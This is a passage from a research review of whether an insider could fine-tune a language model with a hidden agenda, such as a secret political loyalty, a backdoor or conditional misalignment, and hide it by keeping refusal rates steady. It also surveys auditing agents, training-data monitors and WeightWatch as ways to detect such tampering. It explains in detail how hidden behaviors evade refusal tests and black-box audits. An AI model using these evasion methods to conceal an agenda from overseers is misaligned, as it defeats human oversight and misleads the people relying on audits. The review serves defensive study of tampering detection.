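Freezing worked much better when there was little harmful data. With five harmful examples, an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests, while the one with frozen layers still refused 91% to 96%. Llama's protection held with ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals with 25 examples, and Tulu and Qwen kept some.

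Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into ordinary instruction data, a setup closer to what a company would face with a careless customer. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate after training on 100 examples in total. As a control, the researchers froze the last 18 layers instead of the first 18.

| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
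|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the choice of layers clearly mattered, since freezing the same number at the other end gave almost no protection. The model also learned most of its task. Its loss on unseen examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, which is only slightly higher than without freezing. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally include a few percent of harmful examples, but that it can't protect against an attacker who chooses the percentage.

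Every mixture contained 100 examples, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters. The results with purely harmful data suggest that the number matters, because five harmful examples also did no damage to the frozen model when they were the whole dataset. A 5% share of a much larger dataset might therefore overwhelm the defense.

### When refusal and safety scores disagree

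Freezing did have some effect on how often the six models gave unsafe answers. In OLMo-2-13B, it cut unsafe answers from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, although refusals were near zero with or without freezing. Across the six models with frozen layers, 30% of answers contained no standard refusal but Llama Guard rated them safe, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. In one, the model repeated a request for data-stealing software and then added that such a program was illegal and unethical.

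Across the study, the refusal and safety scorers disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or nearly 11%. Of these, 8,917 matched no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. The other 736 matched a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Treating every safe answer as a refusal would therefore have made the attacked models look much less changed than they were.

The choice of scorer can therefore determine whether an imperfect defense looks like masking. An auditor who counted refusal phrases would have seen a collapse in all six frozen models, while one who looked only at safety ratings would have seen a smaller change, especially in the OLMo models. An auditor who reports both scores would notice that the model had changed how it handles harmful requests even where it gave no dangerous help.

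### Sabotage and side effects

Most of these experiments are sabotage tests, in which the training is meant to destroy refusals. In the masking case, by contrast, the insider trains the model for another purpose, and any loss of refusals is a side effect.

Suppose R is the log-probability that a model refuses a certain harmful request. A small training step of size η on a loss L changes it by approximately

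$$\Delta R \approx -\eta\ \nabla R \cdot \nabla L$$

If the training data consist of harmful requests with compliant answers, lowering L generally makes refusals less probable, so R tends to fall at each step. If the data consist of school math, or examples that favor one supplier, R may fall, stay about the same or even rise. Refusals can still collapse, as they did when Guo and colleagues trained on harmless examples, but the collapse is a side effect that does not itself lower L. A defense that only weakens side effects might work in this case and still fail when the data train the model not to refuse.

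A failed sabotage test therefore doesn't show that refusals would drift during masking. In the results described earlier, SaLoRA kept nearly all refusals after harmless training but few after training on data that were 5% harmful. The second result alone would make the method look like a failure, but the first is what an insider would want. However, plain LoRA did almost as well on the harmless data, so there was little drift for SaLoRA to prevent.

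An experiment that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can still be testing a deliberate attack rather than side effects. The benchmark in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes an attack that uses ten innocent question-and-answer pairs in a training procedure designed to break refusals. It lowered one model's refusal rate from 74% to 6% and another's from 100% to 22%.

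### What is known about side effects

There is little published evidence on side effects for the methods in this section. Vaccine and Booster both report that fine-tuning without harmful data did little damage to safety, even in models without their protection. Vaccine tested this on three datasets and Booster on movie reviews. If ordinary training causes hardly any drift, an insider has almost nothing to mask, but these experiments also can't show whether hardening would prevent drift where it does occur. Movie-review classification may cause unusually little drift, because the model learns to give a short label and gets little practice at following open-ended instructions.

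*TamperBench* found more damage from harmless data, and one hardening method reduced it. Its researchers tested a public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that others had hardened with CRL, a method that reshapes the model's internal representations of harmful text. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. Under malicious attacks, the two models scored the same. The researchers chose the training settings that caused the most harm, whereas an insider would choose settings that caused the least. The scores after harmless fine-tuning therefore probably overstate the drift that an insider would have to hide.

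Hardening a model in advance may not always help when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In full fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues, extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. They did not use Vaccine or Booster, so this is only indirect evidence about those methods.

The original SPPFT experiments remain the most relevant to freezing, because Li and colleagues trained on ordinary and non-malicious backdoor data. The later study by Lee and colleagues did not overturn that result, since it tested the published layers only with harmful examples. Its mixed-data runs are mildly encouraging for preserving refusals, as protection improved when the harmful share fell. However, the lowest share was 5%, so the runs did not measure protection when none of the data is harmful. The study also used only one source of harmful data and at most 100 examples.

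An insider's training data might not resemble either extreme. Data that teaches a model to favor one company may contain nothing harmful and barely affect refusals. Data that teaches deception or subtly bad advice could weaken them much more, or produce conditional misalignment that a refusal test would miss. How well freezing or advance hardening would mask the change may therefore depend on the insider's agenda, which the published tests don't vary.

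## Whether hidden behavior survives when general safety is preserved

The third premise of the masking argument is that a method that keeps refusals steady does not also remove the hidden agenda. If it did, it would not help an insider. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a narrow harmful behavior into a model while trying to keep the rest of its behavior normal.

Several of these experiments concern emergent misalignment. A model trained only to write insecure code, for example, may start giving dangerous medical advice or praising Nazis. An honest developer wants to prevent this because it is harmful. An insider whose goal is the narrow behavior would also want to prevent it, because general misalignment, like refusal drift, is a conspicuous side effect that could prompt an investigation.

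### Defenses that leave the narrow behavior intact

Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses a company could apply while fine-tuning a model on a customer's data. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. After training Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, they tested it with 24 open-ended questions on general topics and 30 unseen questions from the same field as the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

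The defenses included a KL penalty and mixing in ordinary, harmless examples, chosen either at random or because an aligned model assigns them much higher probability than misaligned models do. The researchers also tested two methods that encourage bad behavior during training, and are removed afterward, to reduce the pressure on the model to learn it. Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with malice to the model's internal states. Inoculation prompting adds to each training prompt an instruction to be malicious.

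Each cell below gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, then the share to questions from the training field.

| Defense (Kaczér and colleagues) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| Random harmless examples | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |
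| KL penalty | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| Persona vector | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% / 53.2% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 17.9% / 14.7% |

With the selected examples, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.3% to 0.8% for the model trained on bad legal advice. On legal questions, it barely changed, from 22.7% to 21.7%. The other three datasets show the same pattern. An auditor who asked only general questions would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the model still gave harmful legal advice about as often as before.

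Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they want a defense to interfere as little as possible with what the model learns from the customer's data. This also supports the masking argument, because it is direct evidence that a method can suppress a conspicuous side effect of harmful training without removing the harmful behavior itself.

The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave similar but weaker results. After training on legal advice, selected examples reduced general misalignment from 40.8% to 4.0%, but misalignment on legal questions only from 31.3% to 27.2%. Random examples reduced both slightly more, so the selection method did not help in this case. With more of the selected examples, general misalignment fell below 1%.

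Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The scoring rule also excludes incoherent answers, which made up about a third of the 7B model's answers to legal questions, with or without the selected examples. The in-domain figures may therefore understate how much bad advice the model gave.

Incoherence was also a warning sign in the 7B model. Even with the selected examples, it answered 15% of general questions incoherently after training on legal advice, compared with 1% before any fine-tuning. An auditor checking for a general loss of quality would have noticed this. But incoherence is not a dependable sign, because one variant of mixing brought the 32B model's rate below 2% and left its bad legal advice in place.

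### Why the KL penalty weakened the narrow behavior

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, which answered legal questions badly, so the penalty directly opposed any change in how the model answered those questions. The harmless examples rewarded good answers to general questions and covered no legal ones. They could affect legal advice only indirectly, to the extent that the model processes legal and general questions in similar ways.

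To explain why a few harmless examples have so much effect on general misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can become broadly misaligned with smaller weight changes than it needs to become misaligned in one field alone. On this account, becoming generally malicious is the easy way for a model to fit a dataset of bad legal advice. Once the data also include good answers to general questions, a generally malicious model fits them poorly, so training favors a model that misbehaves only on legal questions.

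Persona-vector steering presumably weakens narrow misalignment for another reason. If general malice contributes to both the bad legal answers and the bad general ones, a method that keeps the weights from learning malice should reduce both. Insecure code was an exception, because steering barely changed the narrow behavior. Perhaps a model can learn to write vulnerable code without any broader malice.

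For the model trained on insecure code, a weaker KL penalty cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left misalignment on coding questions at 50.2%. For legal advice, every penalty Kaczér and colleagues tried that was weak enough to leave most of the bad advice also left most of the general misalignment. Whether a KL penalty on the training data removes a hidden behavior therefore depends on the behavior.

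Kaczér and colleagues did not measure refusal rates, and their general questions were not requests that a model should decline. They also removed refusals from the selected examples, because including them made the model's answers less coherent. A method that prevents emergent misalignment this well could still let refusals drift.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

The low rates of general misalignment may be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several common defenses confine general misalignment to prompts that resemble the training data instead of removing it.

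In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with three training runs for most mixtures. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, and collected 100 answers to each. They asked every question both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. That instruction is unrelated to harm but resembles the format of the coding data.

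| Insecure code in the mixture | Prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | coding-style | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | coding-style | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models showed almost no misalignment without the coding cue, even when 90% of their training data was insecure code, but with the cue they gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% barely reduced misalignment in GPT-4o. On some questions, misalignment was higher with a moderate share of insecure code than with a large one.

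Dubiński and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can fit bad examples. It can become worse in general, or it can become worse whenever a prompt has certain features, such as a code template. Harmless data counteract the general change but do much less against the conditional one, because the harmless conversations lack those features.

A second experiment is closer to what a hidden agenda might look like, because the harmful and harmless data differed only in subject. The researchers trained the models on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing. GPT-4o, trained with a fifth of the recipes poisoned, gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time on three questions that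 the paper highlights. The same model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

These rates are low, and an auditor who did not know which subject triggers the behavior would see far lower ones. If one test prompt in a hundred resembled a coding task, and a model misbehaved on 22% of those prompts and never on others, its overall rate of misaligned answers would be 0.22%, which an auditor could easily take for noise.

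The same problem could affect refusal tests. A model might refuse harmful requests in the standard wording but comply when they are written in the format of its fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this. An auditor with the fine-tuning data could check by repeating the refusal test in that format, although a tampered model's training records may be incomplete.

### Other ways that misalignment becomes conditional

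Inoculation prompting can itself create cues that trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil. The finished models were mostly well-behaved with no system prompt, but became misaligned under some harmless prompts, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking." The original model and one trained on secure code did not.

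In other experiments in the study, the researchers trained models to take on Adolf Hitler's persona, using an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters. The persona returned in some models even when a prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. With one prompt, models from some training runs never took on the persona, while models from others did so 90% of the time. An auditor who knew the inoculation prompt could not have predicted which prompts would bring the persona back.

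The researchers found two changes that reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, mixing in a model's reports about itself prevented emergent misalignment better than ordinary examples did. Combined with inoculation prompting, the self-reports also reduced misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt.

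Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small datasets. They did not test reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, though they note that developers often use it to train frontier models.

### What later safety training removes

A developer who didn't know about the tampering might train the model further for ordinary reasons. If that removed the hidden behavior, an insider would have to tamper late or tamper again.

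Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 0.41% of the time under the coding-style prompt and about 0.1% of the time without it. Each rate is based on 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models), so there were roughly ten misaligned answers with the prompt and two or three without it.

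Most of the conditional misalignment disappeared, although Dubiński and colleagues stress that some survived. The rate was 0.41%, far below the 25.0% that GPT-4o showed when the researchers mixed a small amount of harmless data with the insecure code. This may be partly because the later training contained many more harmless examples, and partly because it came last. The result is mildly encouraging for developers. But the researchers counted only answers to general questions, so they did not show whether the models still wrote insecure code. An insider whose agenda resembled the insecure code would care more about that than about the general misalignment.

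Later safety training may also work less well outside chat. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

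### A secret loyalty that barely changes ordinary chats

Emergent misalignment arises by accident during training, but Lamerton and Roger studied models that had been deliberately tampered with. These models encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician.

The researchers built models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On 200 new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations where the user had no extreme intent, and at most 1% of the time when the user's intent was extreme but concerned a different politician.

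On ordinary chats, the average KL divergence from the original model was below 0.006 at all three sizes. For a model that begins a refusal with a probability of 90%, a divergence of 0.006 would correspond to a fall to about 86%. The researchers had used a KL penalty on ordinary chats during training, so a small divergence on other ordinary chats is expected. Later versions, trained on more diluted data, had larger but still small divergences of 0.020 to 0.024.

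A low average on ordinary chats is compatible with a drastic change elsewhere. If a share f of conversations meets the condition for the loyalty, the average divergence is

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}} = (1-f)\,k_{\text{ordinary}} + f\,k_{\text{active}}$$

where k<sub>ordinary</sub> and k<sub>active</sub> are the averages in the two kinds of conversation. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 meets the condition and that the divergence there is 5, which would mean almost entirely different answers. This adds 0.0005 to the average. An auditor could not tell such a small addition from the effects of harmless fine-tuning.

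These models come closest to demonstrating the third premise directly, because they combine a method for preserving ordinary behavior with a working secret loyalty. They also show that the method's effect depends heavily on where developers apply it. Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the harmful training data, which removed most of the bad legal advice. Lamerton and Roger applied theirs to ordinary chats, where the loyalty was not supposed to appear, and the loyalty remained strong. They did not report an otherwise identical model without the penalty, so their experiment does not establish whether, or how much, the penalty weakened the loyalty.

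The study doesn't include a standard refusal test either. The closest measure is how rarely the loyalty appeared in the near-miss conversations. Some of these included requests for help with extreme acts on behalf of other politicians, which a safe model should decline. But the models had been trained to decline in such cases, and the researchers counted only whether the loyalty appeared. The high scores therefore don't show that the models still refused other requests, such as for malware or weapons, as they had before.

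This loyalty also overlaps with refusal, because the model helps with requests that the original model should decline. A refusal test could therefore detect it if the test included the right politician and the right kind of user, but would miss a loyalty that only slanted legitimate advice.

### What black-box audits found

Lamerton and Roger ran black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, at five levels of prior knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions under which the loyalty appears.

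The researchers tried five fixed techniques. An auditor could ask the model about its loyalties, write the beginning of its answer, or write the beginning of what looked like its private notes. The auditor could also have the model continue plain text outside the chat format or write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

When the auditor did not know the politician, the techniques detected the loyalty in none of the 1,350 answers from the three models. The auditor knew the conditions for the loyalty in a third of these cases. When the auditor knew the politician but not the conditions, the techniques succeeded in 21 of 450 answers, or about 5%. Direct questions worked best, with a success rate of 17% on the 7B model.

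The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. Without the politician's name, its scores did not reliably separate the tampered models from the originals. Even with full knowledge, the results were hard to interpret, because people who read the transcripts found loyal behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of 20 conversations with the three tampered models, but in 70% of those with the untouched 1.5B model. A small model may go along with an extreme user simply because its safety training is weak.

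Comparing politicians worked better. In one audit of the 7B model with full knowledge, the fixed techniques found apparent loyalty 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor with a short list of suspects could use this approach, but without one they would have to try every plausible politician, company or government, each under many possible conditions.

The loyalty also appeared less often outside the setting in which the models had learned it. It fell from about 70% in the researchers' test conversations to 40% or 50% in Petri's. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in 56% to 65% of the test conversations but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits, most of them run without full knowledge. The lower rate makes the loyalty harder for auditors to detect, but also less useful to the insider, who wants it to work with real users in situations that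 the training data did not anticipate. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more reliable.

### Looking at the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They took three datasets with different shares of poisoned conversations and randomly chose 100 conversations from each. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

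| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages are based on too few conversations to show how fast the monitor's precision declines as the poison becomes rarer. The 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 92% for 5 out of 7, and 6% to 79% for 1 out of 3.

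The table also suggests that the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 conversations from the first dataset should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave its top rating to five. This need not matter much in practice, since a single clear example of a model encouraging political violence would justify an investigation. It would matter more for an agenda whose training examples look innocent individually. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers might craft data to evade such a monitor entirely.

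### Which audit tools found concealed behaviors

Lamerton and Roger audited one kind of loyalty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of behaviors, using 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors, and all still showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama. This is only limited evidence that hidden behavior survives further training, because the later training also reinforced it.

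An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and choose the model's system prompt. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the hidden behavior.

| Tool available in addition to chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Success rate |
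|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, used by the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal states toward honesty | 22.3% |

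The three best tools used a second model to write dozens of varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used the techniques or used them badly. The agent never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. Some tools hurt the agent's performance. It relied too much on the Petri summaries, and honesty steering led models to confess to bad behaviors they did not have.

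Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, which makes the agent's success in detecting this behavior especially relevant to secret loyalties. The agent rarely noticed it through chat alone. When the agent could have these models write users' messages in many contexts, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

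Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing unless they already knew the politician. They used only ten handwritten prompts for each technique, while the agent could generate up to 100 contexts at a time. The loyalty they tested for also required a more specific kind of conversation. Either difference could explain why the technique failed. Their result shows that a small set of black-box tests is inadequate, but not that a larger set would fail.

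Success also depended heavily on how the researchers created the hidden behavior. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools that examine the model's internal states helped with some groups but not others (see the next section).

The overall rates are probably too optimistic for real tampering. The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Several behaviors, including flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. This may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely.

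### Side effects that gave models away

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked for unintended changes and found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned, almost all from models that had undergone one type of training. They traced the problem to an error in the training data, corrected it and retrained the models.

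The error and its effect were unrelated to refusals or the hidden behaviors. An insider could make a similar mistake, and an auditor who watched only the refusal rate would miss the result. After the correction, the researchers tested three models more closely. The models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. They sometimes invented facts, went off topic or produced inappropriate content, though the researchers consider such effects normal for narrow fine-tuning. These checks did not include refusal rates.

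### The missing experiment

These studies support the third premise for behavior confined to one subject or to rare situations, but only indirectly, because none reports refusal rates with and without a safety-preserving method. Kaczér and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues measured general misalignment. Lamerton and Roger measured KL divergence and audit success, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured mainly audit success.

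Literature searches found no study that makes this comparison in a model with a hidden agenda. Research on backdoors that switch off refusals examines refusals when the trigger is absent, but in that research the loss of refusals is the attacker's aim, not a side effect.

A direct test would need four versions of the same model. Two would be trained to have a hidden agenda, one with a safety-preserving method and one without. The other two would be trained on similar data with no agenda, again one with the method and one without. Before and after training, the researchers would measure refusals on prompts that the method had not used. They would also measure how strongly the agenda appeared.

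The first premise would hold for an agenda if refusals fell more in the unprotected model with that agenda than in its clean counterpart. The second would hold if refusals stayed level in the protected model with the agenda. The third would hold only if the agenda were about as strong in the protected model as in the unprotected one. Researchers who measured only refusals could mistake the loss of the agenda for successful masking.

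Such a test would have to be fairly large. Lamerton and Roger used 200 conversations to measure an activation rate of about 70%. Two independent measurements with that many conversations each must differ by about nine percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate weakening of the agenda could go unnoticed. Researchers would also need to train each version several times, since models trained on the same data can differ in safety by chance.

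A partial test would take much less work. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, and the original Llama is public. Anyone with enough computing power could give them all the same harmful requests and see whether the tampered models refuse less often than the original. This would show whether the 14 kinds of hidden behavior tend to change how often a model refuses, but it would not test masking.

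## Evidence left in the data, weights and activations

An insider who keeps refusals steady still has to train the hidden agenda into the model. That training uses a dataset and changes the model's weights and activations, and a defender with access to these can search them for the agenda without counting refusals. Most of the methods compare the suspect model with the model before fine-tuning, so the defender also needs a copy of the earlier model that the insider could not have altered.

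### Agents that audit the data and both models

A defender can start by reading the training data, or by having another model rate it, as Lamerton and Roger did. Either check can fail even if it covers every example. Researchers have encoded harmful training content so that neither people nor automatic filters recognize it.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that can follow up on what it reads. It can view training examples, request a summary of the dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run code. It can also test the fine-tuned model on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to resemble the training data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider sets the threshold for calling a job malicious.

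The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight published attacks and five harmless datasets, then audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. All the attack datasets had passed an ordinary content filter. Many of the attacked models also looked fairly safe on the standard harmful prompts, so an ordinary refusal test would have found little wrong with them. They gave harmful answers only when the prompts imitated the training data.

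| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected, 1% false alarms | Attacks detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful prompts | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, questions and standard prompts | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Examples, questions and adapted prompts | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
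| The same, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless when the agent could not see the training data. The training examples helped because the agent could learn from them which prompts to try. In the two attacks with encoded data, it worked out the encoding, used it to question the model and decoded the harmful answers, though it caught one attack less often than the other. Dataset summaries helped it find a few harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the training data was only number sequences.

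The 1% column is imprecise. Five harmless models audited 20 times each make 100 audits, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 out of 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, and repeated audits of the same five models provide less information than audits of 100 different ones. This imprecision probably explains the jump in the last two rows, where the ability to run code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the same change makes almost no difference. One or two harmless models with unusually high scores would be enough to produce the jump.

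### What these error rates mean for a provider

Egler and colleagues conclude that a detection rate of about 50% with 1% false alarms would still often let attackers through. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 fine-tuned models, 100 of them malicious, the agent would flag 56 malicious models and 99 benign ones at the measured rates, so a flagged model would have a 36% chance of being malicious. Flagging models by refusal drift raised that chance to 14% at most in the same example. If only 10 of the 10,000 models were malicious, the agent's 36% would fall to about 5%.

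A provider could therefore use the agent to choose jobs for human review, but if it blocked every flagged customer, most of those blocked would be honest. Passing the audit is weaker evidence, lowering the chance that a job is malicious only from 1% to about 0.4%. An attacker who could submit three jobs, each with a 56.2% chance of detection, would get at least one through 82% of the time if the audits were independent. A provider would have to watch for repeated attempts as well as auditing single jobs.

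A developer guarding against insiders has fewer important training runs to check than a company that serves thousands of customers, so it can audit each one several times and investigate more false alarms. Egler and colleagues tested a setup in which a supervising agent reviewed ten separate audits. When the agents could only read training examples and question the models, this setup detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

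Unlike a secret loyalty, most of these attacks were meant to produce harmful answers on request. The agent is instructed to check whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it responds harmfully to ordinary ones. A model that quietly favored one supplier might do nothing that counts as a serious risk under these instructions. The developer would need to tell the agent to check for favoritism too, and the measured detection rates might not apply to favoritism.

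The agent sometimes gave harmless fine-tunes a high risk score because their safeguards had weakened slightly. For instance, a model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent would probably raise fewer of these false alarms if honest teams used methods that keep refusals steady. Those methods could hide tampering from a refusal test, but they might make this audit more precise.

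### Finding new behavior in the weight update

A defender may have no training data, or may not trust the records. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, present a method called WeightWatch that needs only the two models and some ordinary conversations:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, giving ΔW. WeightWatch does this for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the layer's results into the model's running internal state.
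2. Use singular value decomposition to split each difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

3. Keep the directions u<sub>i</sub> that belong to the 20 largest values σ<sub>i</sub> in each matrix.
4. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. At every token, measure the cosine similarity between the activation a and each direction, cos(a, u<sub>i</sub>) = a·u<sub>i</sub>/‖a‖, and record the lowest and highest values.
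5. Flag any later conversation in which a similarity falls outside its recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

In step 2, v<sub>i</sub> is a pattern in the matrix's input, u<sub>i</sub> is the direction that fine-tuning adds to the output when that pattern appears, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the effect. The idea is that the largest parts of the difference correspond to the main things the model learned.

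Suppose that fine-tuning changed a layer with two inputs and two outputs by

$$\Delta W = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 3\\ 0 & 4\end{bmatrix} = 5\begin{bmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

There is only one part, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). An input of (1, 0) doesn't match v, so the layer's output stays the same. An input of (0, 1) does match, and the layer adds (3, 4) to its output. If the activation would otherwise have been (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to u rises from 0 to 0.98. If the similarity never exceeds 0.3 in ordinary conversations, WeightWatch flags this input.

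The false alarm rate falls as the method sees more ordinary conversations. The newest of n similar conversations has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate should reach 1% sooner, because one odd conversation often sets new highs or lows in several directions at once.

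Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine types of backdoored model, each trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appears. For eight of the nine, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered outputs on their first appearance, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It flagged only 66.7% for the ninth, which the researchers attribute to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations. Different words gave a much better result. On five models trained with a poisoned form of reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered inputs. A competing method that uses only the model's outputs caught 0.3% to 32% of them at a false alarm rate of 2%.

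These results are encouraging for detecting masking, because a backdoored model can refuse every harmful request in an ordinary test. But as a monitor, WeightWatch catches the backdoor only when someone uses the backdoor. False alarms are also a problem when the behavior is rare. If an agenda were active in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 real cases, and a monitor with a 0.5% false alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

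### Why a broad loyalty is a harder target

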